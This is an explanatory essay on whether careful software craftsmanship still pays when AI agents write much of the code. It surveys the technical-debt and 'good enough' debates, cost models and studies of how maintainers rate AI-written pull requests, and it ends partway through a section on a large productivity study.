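# Good-enough AI code and the value of craftsmanship in software engineering

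## What do "craftsmanship" and "good enough" mean in software?

Software craftsmanship is the practice of building software with care and skill, including in the parts that users never see. Good-enough software meets its buyer's actual needs at acceptable cost and risk, without further refinement. Programmers have argued since at least the early 1990s over how much care a business should pay for. AI systems have reopened the argument by writing working programs very cheaply and almost immediately. Firms must now decide whether a better-made version is worth more to them.

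Martin Fowler (2019), in *Is High Quality Software Worth the Cost?*, imagined two applications that track and predict flight delays. They do the same job, look equally elegant and have hardly any defects. One has neatly organized code and sells for $10, while the other has tangled code and sells for $6. A customer comparing them when buying has no reason to pay the extra $4.

Suppose both programs treat a flight as late once it runs fifteen minutes behind schedule. The careful programmer writes that number once, gives it a name such as "lateness threshold", and uses the name everywhere else. The hurried programmer types 15 in the list of flights, the code that sends alerts, and the monthly report. The same files also use 15 for the number of flights that fit on a page. Both programs give identical answers. Then a customer asks for a threshold of twenty minutes. The careful programmer changes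 one line, while the hurried one has to find every 15 and work out which ones mean lateness. If the hurried programmer misses one, the alerts might disagree with the report.

Mess of this kind is common, and people produced plenty of it before AI did. *What is the quality of software that AI writes?*, a programmer's account of working with GPT 5.5 and 5.6, lists unexplained constants of this sort, near-duplicate functions in different files, files left unsplit even beyond 10,000 lines, and often two to three times as much code as the job needed.

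External quality is what users can observe, such as correct results, speed and reliability. Internal quality is how well the code is organised, which affects how easily people can understand and change it. Fowler uses these terms and, in *Tradable Quality Hypothesis*, credits the programmer Kent Beck with the distinction. Over time, poor internal quality also affects users, through missing features and defects. In Fowler's story, the neat application gains new features every week while its rival struggles to release even one, and after some months the rival's customers notice and leave.

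Ward Cunningham (1992), in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, supplied the metaphor that programmers now use for this delay. While working on a program to manage portfolios of short-term securities, he observed that immature code could work fine and completely satisfy the customer, yet make a program impossible to master if there was enough of it. Shipping first-draft code, he wrote, "is like going into debt". A little debt speeds development if the team soon repays it with a rewrite, and until then every minute spent on "not-quite-right code" counts as interest. Technical debt has come to mean the extra future work created by a shortcut in today's code. Cunningham meant code that reflected a partial understanding of the problem, but the term now also covers code written badly on purpose, which he was not excusing.

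Fowler's *Technical Debt* (2019) illustrates the metaphor with numbers. A confusing code structure makes a four-day feature take six days, and cleaning it up would take five. Cleaning up first would bring the total to nine days instead of six for one feature, 13 instead of 12 for two, and 17 instead of 18 for three, so it saves time only from the third feature on. The extra work is the interest on the debt. Unlike interest on a bank loan, it is due only when someone has to change the code, so a bad module that nobody touches adds no work. Fowler also concedes that nobody can measure these quantities accurately, which leaves much room for disagreement about when to clean up.

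### The dispute before AI

The phrase "worse is better" comes from Richard Gabriel, who worked at Lucid, a company built around the programming language Lisp. He wanted to explain why the operating system Unix and the language C had spread so widely while Lisp had not. *The Rise of Worse is Better* contrasts two schools of design. The one he associated with MIT wanted "the right thing," a design that was correct, consistent and complete, even if that made it hard to build. The other, which he called the New Jersey approach, cared most about keeping the software simple to build, and would give up some completeness and even a little correctness to do so.

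Gabriel's example was a program that asks the operating system for a lengthy job and is interrupted halfway through. The MIT school held that the system should back out and return the program to the point of its request. Unix let its routine finish and sometimes return an error code, and left every program to check for the code and try again. That kept Unix simple but gave everyone who wrote programs for it a little more work. Gabriel thought Unix had made the better choice. He argued that simple software spread because it was easy to move to small, slow machines and offered perhaps 50 to 80 percent of what people wanted. Once it had spread, there was pressure to improve it.

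People who quote the slogan "worse is better" tend to forget two of Gabriel's conditions. The half-finished solution "has to be basically right", and its implementation must be kept simple above all else, which is a form of internal quality. Gabriel was defending incomplete software with a simple implementation. Tangled code lacks the simplicity and portability his argument depends on. Gabriel himself had doubts about the argument. In *Worse is Better is Worse*, written under the pen name Nickieben Bourbaki, he complained that Gabriel had been "dangerously wrong" to publish the original essay in the June 1991 issue of the magazine *AI Expert*.

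"Good enough" entered the discussion a few years later as a project management term. Ed Yourdon's *When good enough software is best* (1995) starts from the sign that tells customers to pick two of fast, cheap and right. Yourdon observed that customers want all three, and that software teams fail to strike a rational balance among cost, schedule, staffing, functionality and quality. He recommended choosing the balance deliberately. James Bach, a software testing specialist, took up the same theme in *The Challenge of "Good Enough" Software* (1995) and in a 1997 article subtitled "Beyond the Buzzword".

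The idea drew criticism from the beginning. A critic writing for InformIT summarised Bach's position as making rational choices in market-driven projects, so that a company may ship with bugs as long as they are the "right" ones. The critic urged developers to ridicule these "pseudo-economic arguments" and resist the belief that bugs are inevitable. In January 2002, Yourdon published an advisory titled *Microsoft Discovers that "Good Enough" Isn't Good Enough*.

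Andy Hunt and Dave Thomas gave the idea its best-known form in their book *The Pragmatic Programmer* (1999), and explained it to Bill Venners (2003) in *Good Enough Software*. Hunt estimated that the space shuttle's software cost roughly a thousand dollars a line, which makes sense when lives and billion-dollar spacecraft are at stake but would ruin most companies. Thomas proposed asking users whether they would like their software in two months with a few rough edges, or in seven years, polished to perfection. Their answer becomes part of the specification, like any other requirement. He said a programmer who insists on perfection whatever the user wants is being arrogant, since the user may not want to pay for it and may no longer need the software when it is finished, as with polling-booth software delivered after the election.

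Hunt and Thomas did not intend "good enough" to excuse carelessness. Hunt thought programmers stopped too early more often than too late, and Thomas wanted every team member to build in quality day to day. Their book states that the phrase "does not imply sloppy or poorly produced code". The blog post *The phrase "good enough" isn't fit for purpose* (2023) quotes this line but complains, with some justice, that the words suggest the opposite.

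Thomas's proposal doesn't work for internal quality, though. Users can choose between rough edges and polish because they can see them, but nobody outside the programming team can see internal quality, so nobody outside it can sensibly decide how much to ask for. Cunningham's customers were content with code that was becoming unmanageable. Only the programmers can hold the code to a standard of internal quality.

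The craftsmanship movement took up that responsibility. It grew out of the Agile Manifesto of 2001, in which a group of programmers, including Hunt and Thomas, declared that they valued working software over comprehensive documentation. Doug Bradbury (2014) recalled in *Five Years of Raising the Bar* that by 2008 Agile conferences were drawing more and more coaches and fewer and fewer developers, and people discussed software development without discussing code. At that year's conference Robert C. Martin proposed adding the value "Craftsmanship over crap" to the manifesto, but it was never added. In 2009 Bradbury and a handful of others wrote the Manifesto for Software Craftsmanship, which more than 36,000 people have signed, according to t2informatik's *software craftsmanship*.

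Each of the manifesto's four values extends an Agile value: well-crafted software as well as working software; steadily adding value as well as responding to change; a community of professionals as well as individuals and interactions; and productive partnerships as well as customer collaboration. Some readers found these additions harmless and slightly redundant. Microsoft's *Do we really need a manifesto for software craftsmanship?*, a blog post by a manager whose teams had signed the Agile Manifesto, concluded that the new manifesto "can't hurt, I guess".

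Bradbury gave two reasons for the first of these values. The economic one is that well-crafted code keeps a project productive in the long term. The other appears in *Maturing the Manifesto* (2008), a post he wrote while the idea was forming, which borrows the sociologist Richard Sennett's definition of craftsmen as people "dedicated to good work for its own sake". A firm can test the economic reason against its accounts, but not Sennett's, which concerns the worker.

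Dan North criticized this point in *Programming is not a craft*, a post that was circulating by January 2011. He compared software to plumbing, saying that people who are not plumbers want hot water and do not care how the pipes look. North wrote that the movement risked "putting the software at the centre" in place of the benefit it should deliver, "mostly because we are romantics with big egos". He preferred to call programming a skilled trade. Liz Keogh (2011) objected for a different reason in *Why I didn't sign the Software Craftsmanship manifesto*. She saw programming as only the vocabulary of the work, and compared concentrating on it alone to perfecting one's prose when most communication is non-verbal. Elegant Code's reply to North, also titled *Programming is not a Craft*, argued that clients, like patients, do not always know what is best for them.

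Although their language suggested a wider disagreement, both sides thought the amount of care should fit the job. North wrote in *On craftsmanship* that he wanted software fit for its purpose, not the quickest thing somebody could cobble together. He wanted programmers who were equally comfortable hacking together a disposable script and rigorously testing a complex business calculation, and who had the experience to know which was needed. From the other camp, *Sufficient Design* insisted that "craftsmen are first and foremost pragmatists" who avoid foolish economic trade-offs. The two sides disagreed about who should be trusted to decide how much care to take, and about whether pride in the code helps or hinders a programmer's judgment.

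### Three senses of value

Much of the confusion in this debate, old and new, comes from the word "value". The value of craftsmanship can mean the money a firm gains or saves because its code is better than it had to be. It can also mean the extra pay a highly skilled programmer commands in the labour market, or the worth of the work to the person who does it, which is Sennett's idea of good work for its own sake.

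The price of a skill depends on how scarce it is as well as how useful it is. If AI systems learned to produce beautifully organised code, firms would benefit from internal quality as much as ever but would have no reason to pay a person extra for it. Scarcity can also push the price up. Carlos Baquero notes in *The Last Solo Programmers*, an essay on the blog of Communications of the ACM, that skills often vanish faster than the systems that rely on them. His example is Cobol, an old programming language that is still running in production. If the people who can repair such systems retire faster than the systems are replaced, the price of their skill may rise even though it is no more useful to any one firm than before.

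Baquero's other example is a skill whose price collapsed. In the 1920s, schools trained more than 20,000 people a year to operate the comptometer, a mechanical calculator on which skilled operators pressed several keys at once. Businesses still need correct totals, but they no longer need people with that training to get them.

The value of craft to the programmer doesn't follow either of these very closely. In *Is there space for 'craft' in the world of AI?*, Jamie Tanna quotes a friend whose annual review had more than once described him as a "craft engineer". The friend was thinking of using AI tools to deliver quickly at work and keeping the craft for his personal projects, where he would use no AI at all. His employer might pay him the same as before, or more, but he would be doing the part of the job he cares about in his own time. *The Death of the Software Craftsman* (2026), an essay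 by a programmer with thirty years in the profession, describes the same split firsthand. The programmer can manage teams and talk to non-programmers, skills that will stay in demand however code is produced, but reports being least happy in the years away from code. Programmers' grief over this is real and is evidence of what craft is worth to them, but it is weak evidence about whether a firm should pay for it.

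Fowler saw the danger of mixing these senses well before coding agents existed. He argued that developers who defend quality as a matter of professionalism imply that it costs extra, and so lose the argument with anyone watching the budget. He wanted them to argue from economics alone.

### AI-written code in late 2026

A coding agent is an AI system that reads, writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little supervision. It often submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change to a shared body of code. A reviewer examines the change before a maintainer, the person responsible for that code, merges it. Vibe coding means producing software by describing it to an AI and not reading the resulting code. Andrej Karpathy, who coined the term, spoke of programmers who "forget that the code even exists". Many people, Baquero among them, now use it more loosely for any programming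 in which an AI turns a plain-language description into code. The strict meaning is worth keeping because someone who directs an agent all day but reads every line takes a different kind of risk from someone who reads none.

Coding agents opened more than 40 percent of the pull requests on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, in September 2026, up from 17 percent in March. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) takes both figures from the company's annual report. In a survey by the toolmaker JetBrains, 90 percent of developers used coding agents every week and AI generated 47 percent of code, according to *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026). Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75 percent of its new code, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50 percent the previous autumn. *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its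 New Code* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports this alongside a survey by the company Sonar of 1,149 professionals, who estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42 percent of their code in 2025. These figures measure different things. A pull request may be one line or ten thousand and may never be merged, and "significantly assisted" is a broad category. Nobody has measured the share for the whole industry, but about half is a fair guess for developers who answer surveys, and the share is well above that at some large firms.

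Opinion about what this does to craftsmanship falls into three main camps. *The Death of the Software Craftsman* represents the first, which holds that craft was only ever a means to an outcome. It argues that every technique for building software well, from code review to the careful division of a program into modules, exists so that a person can understand a system and change it safely. If a tool could take any system, however ugly, and correctly make whatever change was described to it, nobody would need those techniques, and customers, who never cared about them, would not miss them. The essay claims that existing tools already do this "in at least some cases" and are quickly coming to handle more. It allows that a small market may survive for careful hand-made software built to a higher standard, just as cabinet-makers survived flat-pack furniture. A bolder version of this view holds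 that code no longer needs human readers.

Others maintain that craft is still worthwhile because it makes changes cheaper and failures rarer. Fowler took this position in 2019, relying largely on skilled developers he knew, who told him that bad code slows them down within weeks. Tanna extends the argument from people to AI agents. AI systems tend to write wordier code than a person would, and since firms pay for AI by the amount of text it processes, a bloated program costs more every time an agent has to read it. If AI companies raise their prices, firms with bloated code will see their costs rise most. *What is the quality of software that AI writes?* adds that people sometimes have to debug code or audit it for legal compliance, and that clear code may be easier for agents to follow as well. Its author once spent half an hour having an agent write a few hundred lines and four hours getting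 it to shorten and simplify them. That is one person's experience, but it suggests that getting good internal structure from an agent still takes extra work. The disagreement with the first camp depends largely on whether an agent, like a person, slows down and makes more mistakes in a tangled program, a factual question that Cunningham had no reason to consider.

A third group expects craft to move from writing code to specifying and checking it. Baquero compares the programmer to a carpenter who uses a power saw to cut pieces to planned dimensions, rather than asking the saw for a nice table. In his account, the craftsman decides on the solution, describes the strategy in a precise prompt, lets the AI fill in the code and inspects the result closely. This takes a deep understanding of how to program the solution oneself, and Baquero worries that people who have only ever prompted will not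 acquire it.

There is good evidence that checking code has become the bottleneck. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms to compare firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Both assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry through to finished software. With agents, the obstacle was code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Firms therefore have more use for people who can judge code than they did when code was written more slowly. Whether firms will pay these people more depends on how many people can judge code and how soon AI systems can do it too.

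## How good does a company need its software to be?

A company that decides how carefully to build a program is weighing money it spends now against money it will spend or lose later. The choice comes down to a sum:

total cost = cost to build + (number of later changes × cost per change) + (chance of failure × loss from failure)

Careful work usually makes a program more expensive to build, but cheaper to change and less likely to fail. Software is good enough when another day of careful work would cost more than it saves. The amount of care needed to reach that point varies widely, because it depends on how often the program will change, which may be never or every week, and on whether a failure would annoy a few users or stop a factory.

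Kent Beck, in *Change*, divides the cost of a change into four parts: understanding what the program does now, modifying it without breaking anything, checking that it will work, and deploying the new version. Automation can make checking and deploying cheap, so good design has to justify its cost by making the program easier to understand and modify. Beck thinks changes make up most of a program's total cost, and asks whether the work before launch came to even 1 percent of it. Alex Ewerlöf (2026), in *Coding is NOT solved*, attributes most of the cost of large production systems to maintenance, reliability, security and similar work. But Beck is describing successful software, which people keep changing for decades. If a firm drops a program after three months, nearly all of the cost is in building it.

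### When care pays for itself

The usual argument for spending more at the start is Fowler's design stamina hypothesis, which he illustrates with a graph of total features delivered over time. A team that neglects design delivers quickly at first, then slows as each new feature becomes harder to fit into the existing code. A team that designs carefully starts more slowly but keeps its pace and eventually overtakes the first. Until the lines cross, a firm can deliver faster by accepting poor internal quality. Afterwards the poor code is both slower and more expensive to work with, which is why Fowler describes the cost of high internal quality as negative.

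The developers Fowler consulted put the crossing only weeks into a project, but he calls his drawing a "pseudo-graph" because nobody can measure how much functionality a team delivers. The hypothesis also limits how much care makes sense. Fowler argued in 2011 that if the purpose of internal quality is speed, a team should tidy code only when it can see how doing so will help it work faster.

Suppose a careful version of a program costs 100 to build and 5 for each later change, while a quick version costs 50 to build and 8 per change. The careful version costs 50 more at first but saves 3 on each change, so the total costs cross after about 17 changes. A firm that expects five changes would save 35 by building the quick version, while one that expects fifty would save 100 by building the careful one.

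The example treats every change alike, but some parts of a program change more often than others. Sandi Metz, in *Breaking Up the Behemoth*, sorts code by how complicated it is and how often it changes. Messy code that nobody changes does no harm, but in her experience the code most important to the business tends to change most and get complicated fastest. Teams notice they have passed the crossing point only after work has slowed, and by then the most important code may be too tangled to repair.

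Metz describes a cost per change that keeps rising. If each change to the quick version made the next one cost half a unit more, care would pay for itself after ten changes instead of 17.

### Measuring the cost of messy code

Shortly before coding agents arrived, *Code Red* (Tornhill and Borg, 2022) tried to measure the difference code quality makes, using 30,737 files from 39 commercial codebases. Adam Tornhill works at CodeScene, which sells the code analysis tool used in the study and whose customers owned the codebases. Markus Borg works at a Swedish research institute. The tool scores each file from 1 to 10, with lower scores for problems such as duplicated code and modules that do too much. The study compared these scores with six to twelve months of records showing which files had defects and how long developers spent on each task.

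Files in the worst group, with scores below 4, averaged 3.7 reported defects each. Healthy files, with scores of 8 or more, averaged 0.25, about a fifteenth as many. A task took 124 percent longer in the worst files than in healthy ones, or about twelve days of elapsed time instead of five. In middling files it took 78 percent longer. On average, the longest task in a file took about nine times as long in the worst files as in healthy ones. That difference may matter more than the average task time to a manager who has promised a delivery date.

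These ratios suggest that the invented example is cautious, since it assumes quick code costs only 60 percent more to change. If the difference were 78 percent, careful code would break even after 13 changes, and at 124 percent, after nine.

Fowler reported the fifteenfold gap in defects as a difference in "defect density" in a note he added to his article in 2024, but Tornhill and Borg counted defects per file, not per line. Bad files may have more defects simply because they are longer. The worst group was also small, with 350 files, about 1 percent of the total. Tornhill and Borg accept that the cause could run the other way, with repeated bug fixes making good code worse, and that differences between organisations could affect the results. They could not disclose how they chose the codebases, and the score is CodeScene's own. They also cite an earlier study by Lenarduzzi and colleagues,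 who scored code with a different tool and found no evidence that breaking its rules affected how long tasks took. *Code Red* is good evidence that bad files and slow work go together, but weaker evidence that cleaning up a bad file would halve the time.

It also leaves open whether excellent code is worth more than decent code, because it grouped together all files that scored 8 or more. *Quality Requirements for Code* (2024), which uses the same score, proposes that differences in quality matter most at the two ends of the scale, so keeping the first flaws out of very clean code could be especially valuable. In *Increasing, not Diminishing*, Borg, Pruvost and colleagues (2024) argue that the returns to highly maintainable code grow. If so, the common intuition that the last improvements are worth least would be wrong for internal quality. Tornhill co-wrote that paper too, and a test by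 people with no connection to the tool would be stronger evidence.

### What a failure costs

Leaving changes aside, suppose a failure would cost the firm 1,000. The careful version has a 2 percent chance of failing in any year and the quick version has a 5 percent chance, so the expected loss is 20 a year for the careful version and 50 for the quick one. The careful version saves 30 a year, which recovers its extra building cost of 50 in 20 months.

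The loss from downtime varies widely between firms. In a keynote talk, *Automating Value-Based Software Engineering (VBSE)*, Barry Boehm (2004) listed the revenue that companies lost per hour of downtime: $275,000 at Intel, $27,000 at Amazon and $3,000 at eBay. Those figures are more than twenty years old, but they differ so much that no single standard of reliability could suit all three companies.

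More testing leaves a firm with fewer defects, but Boehm also accounted for the customers it loses to competitors in the meantime. He estimated both risks for a startup, an ordinary business and a high-finance firm, and added them together. On his figures, a startup runs about the same total risk whether it adds 12 percent or 22 percent to its testing time. An ordinary business runs about 75 percent more risk at 12 percent than at 22 percent, and a high-finance firm runs more than two and a half times as much. At 54 percent, the risk of losing market share far exceeds the risk from defects for all three. *Determining how much software assurance is enough?* (2005), which applies the same approach, concedes that the chances and sizes of losses are sometimes hard to quantify.

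Care can also be worth much more in one part of a program than in another. In Boehm's example of a billing system, a fifth of the customer types account for four-fifths of the value of correct bills. If testers start with the most valuable cases, the benefit exceeds the cost by 58 units after 30 percent of the tests. If they run every test, the benefit only equals the cost.

A firm can make software failures less harmful as well as less likely. Ewerlöf points out that the risk depends partly on how many people use the software, how quickly its operators notice an error, and whether they have isolated its parts so that one failure does not bring down the rest. He says nobody strictly needs to read the code of personal tools, prototypes and throwaway automation, because their owners can tolerate a failure, but he argues that most software that firms pay engineers to build does not fall into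 these categories.

### When AI makes code cheap

Suppose AI cuts the cost of building and changing both versions by 80 percent. The careful version now costs 20 to build and 1 per change, and the quick version costs 10 to build and 1.6 per change. The careful version costs 10 more to build and saves 0.6 per change, so it still pays for itself after about 17 changes. But its savings over 50 changes fall from 100 to 20, an amount a busy manager might reasonably ignore. Firms may well order more changes when changes are cheaper, though, and over 250 changes the careful version would save 140.

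Failures are different, because AI makes code cheaper but not outages. If the odds of an outage and the loss it causes stay the same, craftsmanship still saves 30 a year and now costs only 10 extra, so it becomes a better investment, paying for itself in four months instead of 20.

The result reverses if AI makes only the quick version cheap. Careful code still costs 100 to build and quick code costs 10, so the company needs three years to recover the extra 90.

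| Case | Extra cost of building carefully | Changes until care pays | Time until care pays, counting only failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 50 | 17 | 20 months |
| AI cuts all building and changing costs by 80% | 10 | 17 | 4 months |
| AI cuts only the cost of building the quick version | 90 | 30 | 3 years |

The answer therefore depends on whether AI reduces the effort of writing code carefully as well as the effort of writing it quickly. The programmer who spent far longer having an agent simplify its code than write it was close to the bottom row of the table. Better agents or instructions could move the same job into the middle row.

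The figure of 17 changes also assumes that messy code slows an agent down by the same proportion as it slows a person. Researchers have begun to measure whether it does. If an agent could change the quick version for 1.6 while a person still had to change the careful version for 5, the extra care would save nothing on later changes, and only the risk of failure could justify it.

### Why firms may buy too little quality

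The discussion so far has assumed that a company knows what software it is buying and bears the losses when that software fails. In practice, buyers often cannot judge the code. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) used second-hand cars to explain what happens to a market when buyers cannot judge quality. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* applied the argument to security software and gave a numerical example. There are 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, the lemons, worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer with an even chance of getting either will offer about $2,000. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so only lemons remain, and once buyers realise this the price falls to $1,000.

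Similarly, a company that hires a contractor to write software can't see what a higher bid would buy. A contractor who plans to spend 100 on careful work will probably lose the bid to one who plans to spend 50, even if the company would gladly have paid the difference had it known what it was getting.

The argument is weaker when the firm that writes the code also maintains it, as most sellers of online subscriptions do, because that firm pays to fix its own bad code. But its managers may be no better than an outside buyer at noticing bad code. Tornhill and Borg cite a survey of 1,831 people in which only 10 percent reported that their business manager actively managed technical debt.

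Firms also hurry because an early lead can be worth more than polish. Anderson gives three reasons why software markets tend to have one big winner. A product is more useful when many other people use it, copies cost almost nothing to make after the first, and switching is expensive for customers. He argued that in such a market the policy of "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" is perfectly rational, and that it was unfair to blame it on a moral failing by Bill Gates. In the invented example, if building carefully made the firm late and cost it 200 in lost customers, it would take 84 changes to break even instead of 17. AI weakens this reason for hurrying if it lets a firm build carefully without being late.

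Finally, other people often bear part of the loss when software fails. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might happily spend $100 to protect their own computers from attack, but would hardly spend $1 to stop attackers using those computers against Amazon or Microsoft. Anderson and Moore compare insecure machines to air pollution, because the people who connect them to the internet do not bear the full consequences. Suppose a failure causes a loss of 1,000, of which users bear 800 and the firm only 200. The careful version then saves the firm 6 a year instead of 30, so it takes more than eight years to pay for itself, compared with 20 months if everyone's losses are counted. A firm that refuses to pay for the careful version has no financial reason to change its mind unless liability law or angry customers shift the loss back to it.

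### Shortcuts as options

Firms can also make the opposite mistake and build a well-made product that nobody wants. In *Strategic Technical Debt*, Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari (2026) argue that a quick build works like a call option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later at a fixed price. The firm pays a little to find out whether customers want the product, and pays to fix the code only if they do. If the product fails, the firm throws the code away and never repays the technical debt.

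In their basic model, the quick build is the better choice when

extra cost of building carefully > *d* × [*p* × *R* + (1 − *p*) × *S*]

Here *p* is the chance that the product succeeds, and *R* is the cost of bringing the quick code up to standard if it does. *S* is how much more the firm could salvage from careful code than from quick code if the product fails. The discount factor *d* accounts for money being worth less later than now, and is set to 1 below for simplicity.

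If the careful build costs an extra 50, as before, and repairing the quick code would cost 80, the choice depends on the product's chance of success and on what the firm could salvage after a failure. With a 30 percent chance of success and nothing extra to salvage from the careful code, the expected repair bill is 24, so the quick build is the better choice. It remains so until the chance of success passes 62.5 percent. But if the firm would follow a failure with a related product, and the reusable part of the careful code would be worth 60 more than that of the quick code, the expected benefit of the careful build rises to 66. The careful build is then the better choice, and with these numbers it would be at any chance of success. Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari conclude that "move fast and break things" is good advice when a failed experiment would end the project, but bad advice when it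 would send the firm in a new direction.

They extend the model to a series of experiments. With the settings they chose for illustration, a firm that is 30 percent confident in its product should value a promise to clean up later at less than a quarter of its stated cost, because it will probably never have to keep the promise. As postponed cleanup accumulates, the confidence the firm needs before launching at full scale rises from 57 to 88 percent, because launching means doing all of that cleanup. If the shortcuts do not slow the team down in the meantime, the firm should leave them alone until it commits to the product.

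All of this applies only to what they call strategic debt, which does no harm if the product fails. Toxic debt can do harm whether the product succeeds or not. Designing a program for a single customer is a strategic shortcut, while leaving a security hole unpatched or having no backup is toxic. Typing a setting directly into the code is usually strategic, but typing a password there is toxic. They also warn against taking shortcuts with whatever measures customers' reactions, because the firm ran the experiment to get that information.

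Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari expect cheap code to change this calculation in three ways. Careful building costs less, so a shortcut saves less. Repairs cost less, so firms can make them earlier. Agents also produce shortcuts faster than people check which kind they are. A firm's main problem then becomes noticing whether a shortcut is toxic, rather than deciding whether it saves enough money. They predict that if tools make code cheap without making toxic shortcuts easier to spot, firms will accumulate debt faster and a growing share of it will be toxic.

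They also argue that firms should take fewer shortcuts because the saving is smaller, but this does not follow if repairs become cheaper at the same rate. If the extra building cost falls from 50 to 10 and the repair cost from 80 to 16, the quick build is still the better choice until the chance of success passes 62.5 percent, just as the break-even stayed at 17 changes. Their argument about toxic debt is stronger. In the failure example, the quick version's extra risk costs 30 a year. Before AI, a firm could accept that risk to save 50 on a product it expected to drop within a year. Once the saving is only 10, the cost of the risk exceeds it after four months.

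The paper is purely theoretical and tests none of this. It relies partly on *Faster Code, Deeper Debt?* (Ehsani, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) for signs that AI adds to technical debt. That review covered 104 sources and found that AI assistance often amplifies debt in code, design and documentation. Of these sources, 73 were blogs, forum posts, industry reports and similar material outside the academic literature. The review also found no standard benchmark for measuring the debt that AI creates, which makes it hard to check whether the toxic share is growing.

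## Does AI-written code meet professional standards?

People judge a code change in at least three ways. The quickest is to run automated tests, small programs that give the code some input and check that the result is right. A slower way is to have an expert who knows the program read the change and decide whether to merge it. The slowest is to wait and see whether anyone has to undo or repair the change once it is in use.

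These methods often give different results. Suppose an agent adds a page of late arrivals to the careful version of the flight-delay program, and hard-codes 15 instead of using the named threshold. The tests check that the right flights appear on the page, so they pass. A maintainer who remembers the named threshold would probably send the change back. A maintainer in a hurry might merge it, and the hard-coded number would cause no trouble until a customer asked for a threshold of 20 minutes.

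### Passing tests and passing review

In a March 2026 study, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured how far expert judgments of AI-written code differ from test results. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects. For each issue, an AI agent receives the project's code from before the fix and writes its own, which an automated grader then tests. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects: two from the machine learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx, and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests covering 95 of the issues. All but 31 of the pull requests had passed the automated grader.

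The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. As a baseline, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68 percent of these. Much of the disagreement with the original decisions seems to have been about finishing touches, since the maintainers rated about 85 percent of the human changes as at least four-fifths of the way to being mergeable. METR allowed for this noise by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent, so a model with a 34 percent acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50 percent.

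Even with that allowance, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the automated grader's, compared with 35 points without it. The gap appeared in all three projects. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some were for code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. In others, the change broke something else in the program or did not solve the problem. These last two are failures of external quality that the tests had missed, so only part of the gap reflects craftsmanship. The rest arises because a benchmark's tests catch only what their writers thought to check.

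Maintainers' reasons for rejecting code shifted from model to model. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its code passed the tests and still did not do the job. With Claude 4 Opus, many outright test failures gave way to changes whose only fault was poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on code quality, while OpenAI's GPT-5 was substantially weaker at it than Anthropic's models. This looks like a progression from code that fails, to code that works, to code that a maintainer might want, although five models are too few to establish a trend. METR found that acceptance was rising about ten points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant among only the models that had led the field on release.

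The agents were at an important disadvantage because each had a single attempt and never saw a reviewer's comments, whereas a human developer would normally revise the change and submit it again. METR therefore does not claim that agents are incapable of passing review, and it expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. Other conditions favoured the agents. Maintainers disregarded missing tests, which they would usually insist on, and the tasks were small, with human fixes changing about 17 lines on average. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks and might have recognised some of the human changes.

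The study's biggest limitation now is its age. It included no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released several generations of stronger models.

### What an expert objects to

*Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent* (Doernenburg, 2026) closely examines code that works but that an expert would not accept. Erik Doernenburg, a software engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, asked agents to add GitLab support to CCMenu, a Mac application that shows whether a team's latest software builds succeeded. CCMenu already worked with GitHub, a rival of GitLab.

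Both services answer some requests from anyone, but private information requires a token, a string of characters that works like a password. CCMenu's code therefore marks the token as optional. In Swift, the language CCMenu uses, programmers must then safely handle the case where there is no token. The agent overlooked this and wrote functions for GitLab that always required one. The mistake appeared only at the next step, when new code passed one of those functions a token that might be missing and the program would not compile.

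Doernenburg pasted the error message back to the agent, which changed the calling code to send an empty string whenever there was no token. The program then compiled and more or less worked. But every later programmer would have to know that an empty string meant "no token", and the fix had to be repeated wherever the code called these functions. The right fix was to add one question mark to the function's declaration, marking the token as optional.

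Doernenburg found other problems of this kind. The agent proposed an unnecessary cache and wrote complicated logic for an overlap between users and organisations that exists on GitHub but not on GitLab. In several places it built web addresses from scratch although CCMenu already had functions for that, and its versions often left out a testing feature that those functions offered. Doernenburg noticed these problems because he knew the language and the program, but a user would notice almost none of them.

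His first attempts, including the token episode, were in the summer of 2025 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When he tried again with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the code was better and needed less rework, and he now uses that agent regularly. He still called its output "by no means high quality code". He says this is an anecdote and not a study, but his experience matches the views of METR's maintainers on both the improvement and what was still missing.

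### Surviving in use

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, seems at first to contradict the maintainers. It followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company met the target in the tenth month. By then, about 90 percent of pull requests came from AI, according to the company's own labels.

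The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. It is less certain how much of the increase in output came from AI. Comparing developers before and after they adopted the tools, He and colleagues cautiously estimated that AI raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level, or 2.09 times if AI caused the whole increase.

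As the company produced more code, reverts (pull requests that undo earlier ones) fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. AI-written changes were also merged as often as other changes of similar size. A manager could reasonably conclude from these figures that the company had doubled its output without lowering quality.

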